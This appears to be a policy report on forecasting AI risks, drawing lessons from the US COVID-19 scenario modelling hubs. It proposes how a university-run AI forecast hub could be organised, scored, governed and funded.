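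The choice of score also matters. If the disaster happens, Alice's Brier score is 0.980 and Bob's is 0.998, so Bob's penalty is only slightly larger even though his forecast was ten times too low. A logarithmic score would give them penalties of 4.6 and 6.9, so a hub that asks about rare events should use it.

A surprising event can be strong evidence about which forecasters are better. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and it did. Anyone who had said 25% gave the outcome five times the probability, so that one question shifted the odds 5 to 1 in their favor. We shouldn't wait for this kind of evidence about catastrophes, because the aim is to prevent them.

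### Do accurate forecasters agree about catastrophe?

Knowing who forecasts best on short-run questions may not help us decide whose views about the long run to adopt. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants in its 2022 tournament into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

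So neither optimists nor pessimists can claim that the better forecasters agree with them. But the finding doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for long-run questions. The tournament's groups were almost equally accurate, so there was little difference in skill to compare with their beliefs. With only 38 questions, the measure of skill was also imprecise, which pushes any correlation towards zero. And many of the questions were about subjects such as hydrogen prices, which someone can forecast well without knowing much about AI.

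More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the odds will shift towards the experts by a factor of 9, but if he doesn't, they will shift towards the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09. The question is also about AI's abilities, and people who agree about those can still disagree about the danger.

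The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. A century without such a catastrophe would favour the sceptics by only 1.25 to 1, because the concerned group also thought that outcome was likely.

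The participants therefore looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20% and sees a 30% chance that AI systems will pass some worrying test by 2030. She might say she would raise her estimate of the risk to 34% if they passed and lower it to 14% if they didn't. (The weighted average of the two has to be 20%, or her estimates would contradict each other.) When the result arrives, a hub can score her 30% forecast and, although it can't score the 34% or the 14%, hold her to whichever one applies.

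Researchers already use the tournament's long-run forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of research against the dangers of new technology, treats them as the "gold standard" for estimating the risk of biological catastrophes. They may be the best estimates available, but "gold standard" is too generous a term for forecasts that nobody has been able to test.

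### How the Scenario Modeling Hubs worked

Epidemiologists faced a milder version of this problem in late 2020. Vaccines were about to arrive, and officials needed to plan six months ahead, far beyond the range of reliable forecasts. That December, researchers launched the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which asked modelling teams what would happen under four sets of assumptions.

The four scenarios usually came from two axes with two levels each. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes decisions, which someone can control, from uncertainties, which nobody can. In autumn 2021, for instance, one axis was whether children aged 5 to 11 would be offered vaccines, and the other was whether a new variant would appear. The same factor can be a decision for one reader and an uncertainty for another. The CDC chooses its vaccine recommendations,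 but a hospital has to plan around them.

Runge and colleagues classify the first 17 rounds by purpose. Three compared different decisions, eight explored only uncertainties, and six crossed a decision with an uncertainty. They consider this last design the most important for decision-makers, because it shows whether the best choice depends on something unknown. If vaccinating children helps with or without a new variant, officials don't need to wait to see whether one is coming.

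*The US COVID-19 and Influenza Scenario Modeling Hubs* (Loo, Howerton and colleagues, 2023) describes how a round of projections worked. A coordinating group of 8 to 15 researchers drafted the scenarios and revised them with health officials and the modelling teams in weekly calls. Each team then ran its own model. The teams discussed the results and could revise their projections, for example if someone had misread an assumption. On average, five weeks passed between designing the scenarios and publishing the results. When Omicron arrived, the hub published projections on December 31, 2021 and a revised set 11 days later.

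The hub first pooled projections by taking the median of each quantile, as the forecast hub did. In the spring of 2021 it switched to a linear opinion pool, which preserves the disagreement between models. It usually trimmed the pool to stop outliers from making the intervals too wide. For example, if five models put the chance of fewer than 50,000 admissions at 10%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 95%, the trimmed pool drops the highest and lowest and averages the rest to get 43%. The hub repeated this for every possible number of admissions. In rounds with especially high uncertainty or few models, it favoured the untrimmed version.

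### Scoring projections when the assumptions fail

In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) tried to separate errors due to bad modelling from errors due to failed assumptions in 14 published rounds.

Howerton and colleagues first checked the scenarios' assumptions. If two scenarios assumed that 70% and 80% of people would get vaccinated, the true figure should have fallen between them. They could check 19 of the 28 pairs of assumptions, and the true value fell between the two in 14 of those. The main problem was new variants. In seven of the 14 rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. The hub cancelled another round before publication because Omicron had already made it obsolete.

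To test the models, Howerton and colleagues discarded the weeks after an unexpected variant had taken over. From the remaining weeks, they kept only the scenarios closest to reality, which left 31% of the original combinations of scenario and week.

| Target | Ensemble's error relative to "no change" | Ensemble's error relative to a four-week forecast | Outcomes inside the ensemble's 95% interval | Same, for the median single model |
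|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 0.54 | 1.48 | 79% | 40% |
| Hospital admissions | 0.61 | 1.41 | 80% | 42% |
| Deaths | 0.42 | 2.04 | 78% | 42% |

The ensemble of scenario projections clearly beat the assumption of no change and was much less overconfident than its member models. It did worse than the forecast hub's four-week-ahead ensemble, but those forecasts could use newer data for most of the period. The projections also had an advantage that the forecasts lacked, because the scenarios that best matched events were chosen afterwards.

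Realistic assumptions didn't guarantee accurate projections. The summer 2021 scenarios assumed a range of transmissibility that included the Delta variant's actual value, but the ensemble missed the wave's timing and size, probably in part because vaccine protection faded faster than expected. Across all rounds, the ensemble projected increases in only 24% of the periods when infections, admissions or deaths were rising. In 43% of comparisons, the most accurate projections came from scenarios other than those nearest to reality. Rerunning the old models with the assumptions that turned out to be true would be a cleaner test of the models themselves.

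### The vaccine decisions

The projections were most useful for comparing choices. In November 2021 the CDC's vaccine advisers recommended vaccinating children aged 5 to 11. Loo and colleagues report that the advisers had used projections in which vaccinating this group prevented 7% to 9% of cases, hospital admissions and deaths across all ages by mid-March, even without a new variant.

In 2022 the advisers had to decide who should get an updated booster. The hub projected that offering it to all adults, instead of only those over 50, would reduce admissions by more than 20% and deaths by more than 15%, if as many people took it as usually take a flu vaccine. The advisers recommended the booster broadly. The same round of projections supported the White House's push to have the boosters ready in September instead of November.

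Later rounds compared three possible recommendations: no annual vaccine, a vaccine for high-risk groups, and a vaccine for everyone eligible. *Potential impact of annual vaccination with reformulated COVID-19 vaccines* combined each with two rates at which the virus might escape immunity, and *Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025* did the same with nine teams. Researchers also used the method for the 2022–23 flu season. According to *Responding to the Return of Influenza in the United States*, they combined different levels of vaccine impact and existing immunity, and warned that the season could be as severe as the larger ones before the pandemic.

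A model can compare two scenarios accurately even when its forecast for each is wrong. If it underestimates admissions by 30% both with and without a booster campaign, it still gets the percentage reduction right. That reduction mattered most to the advisers' decision, but it was the hardest number to score because nobody can directly observe what would have happened if they had decided differently.

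### A scenario grid for AI

Suppose that in 2027 a government can afford only one of two measures against AI-assisted hacking. It can restrict the most capable AI models to vetted users, or it can strengthen hospitals' computer security. It doesn't know how quickly freely downloadable models will catch up with the restricted ones.

Teams in the hub forecast how many cyberattacks in 2028 will force a hospital to turn away ambulances. The count includes every such attack, with or without AI. This avoids having to determine how much an AI system contributed, which Jackson and colleagues say investigators often can't do. Each team submits 23 quantiles for each of the four cells. The averages below are invented.

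| Measure | Downloadable models 18 months behind | Downloadable models 3 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the best models | 40 attacks | 90 attacks |
| Strengthen hospitals | 55 attacks | 65 attacks |

The better measure depends on the lag before attackers can get an equivalent model. Restricting access works well if the lag is 18 months but achieves little if it is only three. If the two lags are equally likely, strengthening hospitals is better, with an average of 60 attacks compared with 65 for restricting access. Restricting access is better only if the chance of the 18-month lag is above about 63%.

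The grid also shows the value of knowing the lag before choosing. The government would then restrict access in the left-hand case and strengthen hospitals in the right-hand one, for an average of 52.5 attacks instead of 60. Knowing the lag would therefore prevent an average of 7.5 attacks, minus any that occurred while the government waited to find out.

A hub can turn such a grid into a forecast by giving each scenario a probability and using those probabilities as weights when it combines the projections. Runge and colleagues say the scenarios must then cover the full range of important uncertainties. Two possible lags would not cover that range.

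The assumptions would also go out of date quickly. COVID-19 scenarios lasted about five months before an unexpected variant made them obsolete, and METR's enlarged set of tasks became too easy for the best AI model in just over three months. The hub should announce in advance which developments would end a round early, such as the release of a downloadable model that matches the best restricted one.

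A deeper weakness is that nobody has a model of how attackers respond to restrictions on AI that has been tested as well as epidemic models. Epidemiologists understand roughly how vaccination slows an epidemic and can fit their models to earlier waves. At first, an AI scenario hub would mostly collect structured judgement, and its teams could all be wrong about the same policy. It would still help to know whether the teams disagreed about the lag, which the hub can measure later, or about what the policy would do.

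### When a condition is only a clue

Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, recommend conditional questions because officials can rarely learn from an ordinary forecast how their choices would change the outcome. But a conditional forecast can easily mislead officials. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy will do badly if the Democrats win an election. Voters may elect them because the economy is already bad, so the answer could be "yes" even if a Democratic victory does the economy no harm.

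AI laws have the same problem. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious AI accident next year. Congress would have an 80% chance of passing a safety law after an accident and a 10% chance without one. The law would cut the risk of a major incident in the following year by a fifth, whether or not there had been an accident.

| Situation | Risk of a major incident with the law | Risk without the law |
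|---|---|---|
| After an accident | 40% | 50% |
| After no accident | 8% | 10% |
| Forecast made before anyone knows | 29% | 12% |

All the numbers in the bottom row are correct conditional forecasts. The law reduces the risk, but a reader could easily conclude from these numbers that it more than doubles it. The forecast risk is higher if the law passes because there has then probably been an accident, which is a sign of dangerous AI systems.

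One remedy is to ask for the first two rows separately. That works only if forecasters know what else might affect both the law and the risk, and the number of combinations of these factors grows fast. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to forecast, but Alexander notes that an AI system could do it. At least one company tries something like this, although nobody has studied how well it works. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers are now using *Freeciv*, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

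A hub could also ask its questions just before a vote, when forecasters already know about most of the events that might influence it. But the hub could still score only the forecasts whose condition came true. In the example, Congress passes the law 24% of the time, so the hub would usually have to cancel the forecasts of what happens if the law passes.

Scenario projections avoid the trap if modellers impose the law in one run, leave it out in another and keep everything else the same. The estimated effect then depends on their model of what the law does, and the hub can't check that model by waiting for the outcome.

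### Breaking a disaster into steps

Since at least 1975, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study of reactor accidents, engineers have estimated the risk of events that have never happened. For that study, they divided an accident into smaller failures, estimated the chance of each and combined the estimates. A September 2026 report by Jackson and colleagues on a workshop of 22 experts reviews attempts to do the same for AI.

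One method multiplies the number of attempted attacks by the chance of success at each step, and then by the harm a successful attack causes. Suppose criminals make 200 serious attempts on hospitals a year. They have a 30% chance of getting in, then a 50% chance of reaching critical systems, then a 40% chance of disabling the backups. The overall chance is 6%, so 12 attempts succeed. If AI adds ten percentage points to each step, the overall chance doubles to 12%. If AI also lets criminals make 300 attempts, 36 succeed, three times as many.

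Researchers start from historical data where they have it. They then ask experts how a given score on a hacking benchmark would change each number. Finally, they run thousands of simulations to turn the experts' uncertainty into a range of possible harm.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can give a badly wrong answer if the steps are linked. Suppose a new AI model has an even chance of being good at hacking. If it is good, it succeeds at each of three steps in an attack 80% of the time, and if not, 20%. Each step then has an average success rate of 50%, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5%. But the model's chance of completing all three steps is 51.2% if it is good at hacking and 0.8% if not, so the correct answer is the average of those, 26%. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence, though an AI system that is good at one part of an attack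 is probably good at others.

Bayesian networks, which let the probability of each event depend on its causes, can represent these links, but they require many more estimates. Five quantities have ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten quantities have 45. When data are poor, the extra estimates may add more error than they remove.

The workshop's participants also warned that many of these models give only a lower limit on the risk, because no one can list every way to cause a disaster. A lower limit can show that a danger deserves attention, or which defence would help most against the routes in the model, but not that an AI system is safe enough to release. The models also tend to assume that attackers and defenders don't change their behaviour, although both adapt within weeks.

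Nobody can validate the final risk estimate without the catastrophes it is meant to help prevent, but researchers can test individual steps in it. Some trials measure how much better novice hackers do at a task with an AI model's help. A hub could collect forecasts of the result before such a trial begins and score them soon after it ends. If experts expected AI to raise the success rate from 10% to 40% and the rate rose only to 15%, everyone using their estimate would have to revise it. Even if the forecasts of every step were good, the links between steps would still be untested.

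Jackson and colleagues also favour using several models with different structures. Two models may give different estimates of the total damage but both show that one defence would prevent more of it than another, and that ranking may be all an official needs to know. Their agreement is weaker evidence if both models rely on the same experts and benchmarks. Some researchers have tried using language models to simulate the experts. This could make the problem worse, because the language models' estimates depend on their training data and the language models may resemble the systems under assessment.

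### Planning without a reliable probability

Sarma and colleagues suggest using forecasts of AGI to structure scenarios rather than as dates to plan around. (Language models drafted most of their text under the researchers' direction.) They think governments should prepare for rapid AI progress the way military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. They want agencies to set triggers for revising their plans, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research.

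This is sensible advice, particularly because a trigger can be much easier to observe than the risk itself. But the share of AI research that is automated would be hard for anyone outside the companies to measure. Scenarios alone also aren't enough to decide how much to spend. A government can imagine far more plausible disasters than it can afford to prepare for, so it needs at least a rough idea of which are more likely.

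Critics object that rough ideas written as numbers look like measurements. A figure of 0.12% seems to come from data, when it may be the median of a few people's guesses. Jackson and colleagues raise a similar concern about detailed risk models, whose results can change greatly when weak assumptions change slightly. Caveats don't always help. *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data* stresses that the projections for lifting England's lockdown were plausible scenarios and not detailed forecasts. It adds that modelling was one of the few parts of the government's advice that the public could see, which made it an easy target for opponents of the policy.

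Avoiding numbers would not remove the uncertainty, though, and it would make disagreements harder to see. AI companies' safety policies use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" for the help a model might give someone making a biological weapon. One reader could take that to mean a 5% better chance of success and another a tenfold increase, and neither would notice that they disagreed.

Many decisions also need little precision. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and a programme would halve its probability. If the yearly risk is 1%, the programme is worth up to $5 billion a year, and if the risk is 0.1%, up to $500 million. A programme that costs $200 million a year is worthwhile either way. At $2 billion, whether it is worthwhile depends on which estimate is right, and a pooled estimate of 0.5% would hide that disagreement. A hub should publish the whole range of estimates for such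 a risk separately from its scored forecasts, and state that no track record supports any of them.

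## How could an AI forecast hub be organised and paid for?

A university team could run a first AI forecast hub for about $2 million a year, using public data and free software. A government agency should be the hub's main user, but should not host it or be its only funder. The hardest task might be persuading an agency to say which decisions it would base on the forecasts.

### What already exists

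Most of the parts of an AI hub already exist in separate organisations. Epoch AI and METR measure what AI systems can do, and Epoch AI also tracks the computing power, electricity and money that go into training them. Metaculus collects forecasts, as does the Forecasting Research Institute through LEAP. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test models, sometimes before companies release them.

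AI forecasting still lacks a way to compare forecasts from different sources. For example, an official may want to know whether LEAP's experts, Metaculus's users or a straight line through past scores best predicts the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). She would need forecasts from all three for the same questions, made on the same dates. A hub would collect the same quantiles from each source by the same deadline, keep every file in a public archive and combine the forecasts into one ensemble each month. After a few years, the official could compare the sources' records, and she could use the ensemble in the meantime.

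Metaculus has built part of an AI forecast hub, covering jobs. Its Labor Automation Forecasting Hub, opened in partnership with two philanthropies, continuously updates forecasts of US employment, wages and hours for 2027, 2030 and 2035. When the hub opened, Metaculus forecasters expected employment to fall by about 3% over a decade, while the US government projected a rise of about 3%. Officials should know about a gap that large. But the forecasts come from Metaculus's own platform, so they don't show whether another group would forecast better.

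Sarma and colleagues describe a related weakness in the models people use to predict when AI will reach human level. There are few such models, and a single team or person usually builds each one. Other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, find coding errors or test different assumptions. One influential example, Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors (2020), estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computing power to train a transformative AI system, partly by comparing AI systems with the human brain. Critics have examined its main assumptions.

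The RAND survey warrants some caution because language models drafted most of its text. Its diagnosis also fits long-range models better than it fits measurements of current AI systems, such as METR's time horizons, which outsiders have reanalysed.

The remedies Sarma and colleagues propose include frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, standard question formats and a shared record of each model's assumptions. Together these would make up much of a hub. The standard formats may matter most, because a change of wording can shift people's median dates for advanced AI by decades.

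Climate scientists have compared rival models in this way since 1989. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) extends the method to AI models of weather and climate. Two of its co-authors, Koldunov and Lessig, proposed the project in late 2024. The project uses output formats from climate science's main comparison of physical models, so researchers can evaluate the AI models with software they already have. An AI risk hub could also save time by reusing existing software, in its case hubverse. Kerr and colleagues consider hubverse general enough for other fields, and its licence lets anyone use it for free.

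### Four possible hosts

| Host | Access to data | Independence | Speed | Political exposure | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Best, if a law makes companies report | Weak where the forecasts reflect on the government | Fast with existing staff, slow if it has to hire | High | CDC's COVID-19 hub |
| University | Public data, plus whatever partners share | Good, if its funding is mixed | Weeks, if it already has a funded team | Moderate, through its grants | The original US COVID-19 hub |
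| Non-profit | Public data, and sometimes access to unreleased models | Depends on its donors and on whether it also forecasts | Fast | Moderate, through its donors | The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP |
| International body | Whatever member countries agree to share | Good towards any one government | Slow | Spread across many governments | The World Meteorological Organization's comparison of weather models |

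A government agency has the authority to collect data and can give forecasts directly to decision-makers. CDC's *Behind the Model*, for example, describes how the agency's own forecasting centre coordinates the COVID-19 hub. The nearest US equivalent for AI is a Commerce Department centre long known as CAISI and more recently as CAISSI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Those officials might find it hard to publish a forecast that AI incidents will double, especially just after the White House has announced a safety agreement with AI companies.

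A university would be freer to publish bad news. The university team that ran the original COVID-19 Forecast Hub built its ensemble forecast on Tuesdays and the CDC published it on Thursdays, so officials got a forecast within days from people who didn't work for them. The drawbacks are that university grants end, researchers leave, and companies don't have to share their data with a university.

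Sarma and colleagues suggest a partial answer to the data problem. AI companies would measure, in a standard format, how much of their research AI systems do, and could later share the results with regulators or trusted evaluators. A university hub could score forecasts against an industry total that an evaluator had checked, without seeing each company's figures.

A non-profit could probably start a hub fastest, but the obvious candidates already have other roles. Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute would want to enter forecasts, and Epoch AI would supply target data. If one of them also ran the hub, its rivals might suspect it of choosing questions that suited it.

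Company funding can cause similar suspicion. Sarma and colleagues recall that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of advanced mathematics, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance.

An international body would be harder for any one government to control. *WP-MIP* (2026) describes a World Meteorological Organization project that has gathered forecasts from physical, AI and hybrid weather models in one archive. Anyone can reuse the data if they credit the contributors. But weather services have shared observations for generations and gain from each other's forecasts, while governments that see AI as a race have less reason to cooperate. They could take years to agree on even one definition of an AI incident.

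A university is the best first host. A government's main advantage is its access to confidential data. A new hub doesn't need that access, because anyone can download the ECI and the AI Incident Database. The university should already have a forecasting team, since hiring one could take most of a year. An international body such as the OECD could join later as a user, or take over the archive if several governments came to rely on it.

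### What the bills in Congress would change

This choice might be different if the US had an AI regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals to create one in the Commerce Department. In each, the regulator would set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. None was law on December 4, 2026.

| Proposal | Who would test models | How strict it is | Status in early December 2026 |
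|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before releasing a model | New Senate bill from Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Revised version from Lori Trahan, a Democrat, so far without the Republican who co-led the original |

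Schiff announced his bill on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The current Congress ends a month later, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse. The sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill in January, when Democrats take control.

A law could eventually give a hub much better incident data. The SAFE AI Act would require companies to report incidents, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have required companies to report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency, as in California. Those deadlines appear in *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* (Office of Rep. Trahan).

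The July version of the FRONTIER Act shortened the 15 days to 72 hours. It also listed four kinds of critical incident, and the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of them did not require anyone to have been harmed. A count that included near misses would be larger than a count of disasters alone, so it would give forecasters more data. Whichever bill advances, Congress could make it far more useful to a hub by requiring the regulator to publish the number of reports every quarter.

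Good counts would still take a long time to arrive. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that a proposed federal framework relies on measurements nobody has agreed on, including those of loss of control. It compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also start only 18 months after passage, or around the end of 2028 if Congress passed it in mid-2027.

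Until then, the US has mostly voluntary promises at the federal level. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. There is no stated deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A hub should therefore start with public data and add official counts if they become available.

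### Start with a decision

A hub needs at least one user who has said in writing which decisions the forecasts will inform. Without such a user, the organisers will tend to choose the forecast questions that are easiest to measure, and nobody will notice if the forecasts are useless.

Suppose the UK's AI Security Institute agreed to be the first user, and one of its decisions was when to commission harder tests. Writing them takes six months and costs $200,000. If the institute waits and a new model outgrows the old tests, it will spend six months unable to tell how capable the best models are. It values that loss at $1 million. (All these figures are invented.)

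Let *p* be the chance that a model outgrows the old tests within six months. Commissioning new ones now costs *C* = $200,000 whatever happens. Waiting costs *L* = $1 million with probability *p*, or *pL* on average. The institute should therefore commission the tests if

$$p > \frac{C}{L} = \frac{200{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 20\%$$

The hub can now write a question that fits the decision, such as whether the best ECI score will pass a stated level within six months. It also knows that distinguishing 15% from 25% matters more than distinguishing 60% from 80%, because only the first difference would change what the institute does.

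The institute should publish its threshold before the first round and report each year on what it did. If the forecasts crossed the threshold and the institute did nothing, the organisers should find out why. It may have distrusted the forecast, run out of money, or changed its mind about what the tests were worth. The organisers should replace any target that has influenced no decision after two years.

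### Who would do what

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Choosing targets | A board of five: two people from agencies that use the forecasts, two independent researchers, and one person whom the forecasters elect |
| Keeping the target data | The university's data manager, with a full copy at a second institution |
| Resolving disputes | Three outsiders who don't forecast for the hub |
| Running the ensemble | The university's staff, using public code |
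| Publishing the forecasts | The university and the main user, each on its own website |

The board would choose about six targets a year, starting with the ECI and the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database. The forecasters need a seat on the board because they will be the first to notice when a question is ambiguous or impossible to answer. With one vote out of five, their member could not steer the hub towards questions that suited particular teams.

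On each scoring date, the data manager would save the source's figures and publish the outcome. Anyone could object within seven days. The three outsiders would then have two weeks to apply the written rules and explain their decision. They could not invent a new rule, so if the definition of a target didn't say whether a score from an adapted test setup counted, they would have to cancel the question. The board would then fix the wording for the next round. Teams would lose some work when a question was cancelled, but no one could pick a rule afterwards to make a particular team win.

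If the second institution already held the archive and could run the code, it could open the next round on time and prevent a gap like the one in US COVID-19 forecasting in 2024. Either publisher should also be free to stop publishing while the other continues, as happened with COVID-19 case forecasts.

### People, statistical models and AI forecasters

The hub should accept forecasts from people, statistical models and AI systems, but it should keep them in separate streams, because different kinds of forecasters can make different errors for years and a single pooled number would hide this. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. His own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, while superforecasters on a platform called Hypermind underestimated progress the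 most. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration, but the superforecasters still predicted too little progress.

Separate streams also stop the largest group from deciding the result. If 30 people, 10 statistical models and 80 AI forecasters predicted the next record ECI score in a single stream, the AI forecasters could decide the combined forecast.

| Stream | Entries | Median forecast |
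|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 168 |
| Statistical models | 10 | 172 |
| AI forecasters | 80 | 175 |

AI systems make up two-thirds of the 120 entries, so they would largely determine the median of the whole pool. The hub should instead take the median within each stream and then the median of those three results, which is 172, and do the same for every quantile. If a shared fault led the AI systems to predict 250, the hub's forecast would still be 172.

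Like any median, this one would miss a real jump that only the AI systems predicted. The hub should therefore show the three streams next to the ensemble every month, and the forecasters should discuss any large gap with the main user.

Each stream needs its own rules. Statistical teams should submit their code or a full-page description of their method. AI teams should record the language model and instructions they used in every round, because both can change while the bot's name stays the same. The hub should merge entries that rely on the same language model before it takes the median of the AI stream.

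An AI system's track record should include only forecasts it made before the outcome. A language model may have read the answers to old questions during training, so testing it on them is not reliable, even though it takes an afternoon instead of a year.

The stream of human forecasts will be the hardest to define, because many people will ask an AI system for advice. The hub can't stop them, but it can ask them to declare it. If most of the panel came to rely on the same two or three chatbots, the human stream would in effect be a second AI stream, and the hub should then count the two as one.

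### A monthly round

| Day of the month | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1st | The university publishes the questions and a dated copy of the latest data |
| 10th | Forecasts are due at 11pm UTC |
| 12th | The university publishes every forecast, the three streams and the ensemble |
| 15th | Forecasters and the main user discuss the results |
| Last day | The university publishes scores for any outcome that became final that month |

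Teams should upload their files to a private folder that becomes public only after the deadline. The COVID-19 hub made files public as soon as they arrived, but an AI forecaster could copy 50 such files in seconds.

Monthly rounds would keep the forecasts current without overloading the teams. Weekly rounds would rarely have new data to use, and Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly assessments could be too slow if AI systems gain transformative abilities in the late 2020s. The university should also be able to call an extra round within a week, for instance when a new model sets a record that falls outside the ensemble's 95% interval.

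More forecasting rounds do not provide proportionally more evidence, though. Six targets with quarterly outcomes produce 24 outcomes a year. If teams forecast each outcome in the 12 rounds before it, each team will collect 288 scores a year from only those 24 outcomes, and a single strong AI model could raise half of the outcomes at once. To keep readers from mistaking luck for skill, the hub should report how many separate outcomes each team's average covers.

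### What it might cost

The CDC's 2019 award to Nicholas Reich's laboratory, about $600,000 a year, is the best guide to the cost of a small coordinating team. In the illustrative budget below, only the first line comes directly from a published grant, and the others are assumptions.

| Item | Basis | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating team | The CDC's award to one forecasting centre | $600,000 |
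| Five contracted forecasting teams | A quarter of that award each | $750,000 |
| Panel of 50 people | 12 rounds of 4 hours at $75 an hour | $180,000 |
| Payments to suppliers of target data | Half of that award | $300,000 |
| Computing, including the hub's own AI forecasters | Assumption | $100,000 |
| Dispute panel and a yearly outside review | Assumption | $100,000 |
| **Total** | | **$2,030,000** |

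The first line is probably too low, because salaries have risen since 2019 and the laboratory also had other grants. But the award paid for research as well as coordination. The 13 centres in the CDC's later forecasting network cost an average of about $4 million a year each, but their work was much broader. A total between $1.5 million and $4 million therefore seems reasonable.

The hub would pay for target data, even though the ECI and the AI Incident Database are free, because it would depend on them completely. If the database's editors ran out of money, the hub would lose a target and could not score any forecasts for it that were still waiting for an outcome. In return for payment, the suppliers could promise to publish dated copies of their data and to give notice before changing their methods.

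A cheaper version could rely on volunteer forecasting teams and pay only for the coordinating team and the panel, which would cost $780,000. That might be enough for a one-year trial, but the volunteer teams could drop out at any time, and AI companies can easily hire away good forecasters.

### Who should pay

Public grants can last for years, and they suit a service whose results anyone can use. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI in fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The hub's whole budget would be about 2% of one year's amount. But Congress would have to pass a separate law to provide the money, because an authorisation only permits spending. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that the draft would also have given CAISI a quasi-regulatory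 role, which is another reason to pay an outside host instead of asking CAISI to run the hub.

Philanthropy is usually faster and can pay for a trial before any government is ready. But donors who fund AI forecasting often have strong views about AI, which could bias the choice of questions. A foundation that expects a catastrophe may prefer questions about dangerous capabilities, and one that expects an economic boom may prefer questions about productivity. Donors could suggest targets in public like anyone else, but they should have no seat on the board.

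A levy on AI companies would make the industry that creates the risk pay to forecast it. The budget comes to about $340,000 each if split equally among the six companies that agreed to hire auditors. Similarly, the June draft would have had CAISI collect fees for licensing the organisations that audit AI companies. A compulsory levy is much safer than a donation because a company can't threaten to withdraw it after a forecast it dislikes. But a levy requires a law, so it can't pay for the hub's first few years.

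The hub could also charge for extra questions, which an insurer or a ministry might pay to have forecast. It should keep its main forecasts free so that outsiders can check them. The income from sales would be useful as long as it stayed small. If it grew to half the budget, staff would spend their time on what customers wanted and neglect the public targets.

An AI hub could also save money by sharing staff with other hubs. Holdgraf's *Towards scalable and sustainable networks of community hubs* describes how 2i2c, which runs online computing platforms for researchers, tried charging each community, signing contracts with institutions and using grants that covered many communities. 2i2c now aims to sign one contract for a whole network of communities with similar needs, which saves time on negotiations. The flu, COVID-19 and AI hubs could share a contract for the engineers who maintain their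 software.

No single funder should provide more than 40% of the budget. A workable mix for the first three years would be 40% from a public grant, 20% from each of two foundations and 20% from paid questions. If the public grant ended, the hub would still have about $1.22 million, enough to cover everything except the contracted teams and computing, which together cost $850,000. The hub could continue with its panel and volunteer teams while it looked for a new funder. It should also keep six months of the coordinating team's costs, or $300,000, in reserve.

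### Paying the forecasters

The university should pay the forecasters from the common budget, so that no team depends on a particular donor or company for its income. The five contracted teams would receive about $150,000 each, perhaps enough for one researcher. Their contracts should require a forecast in every round. Each team should bring its own information, such as records of cyberattacks or data on how businesses use AI. Teams from AI companies could take part without pay.

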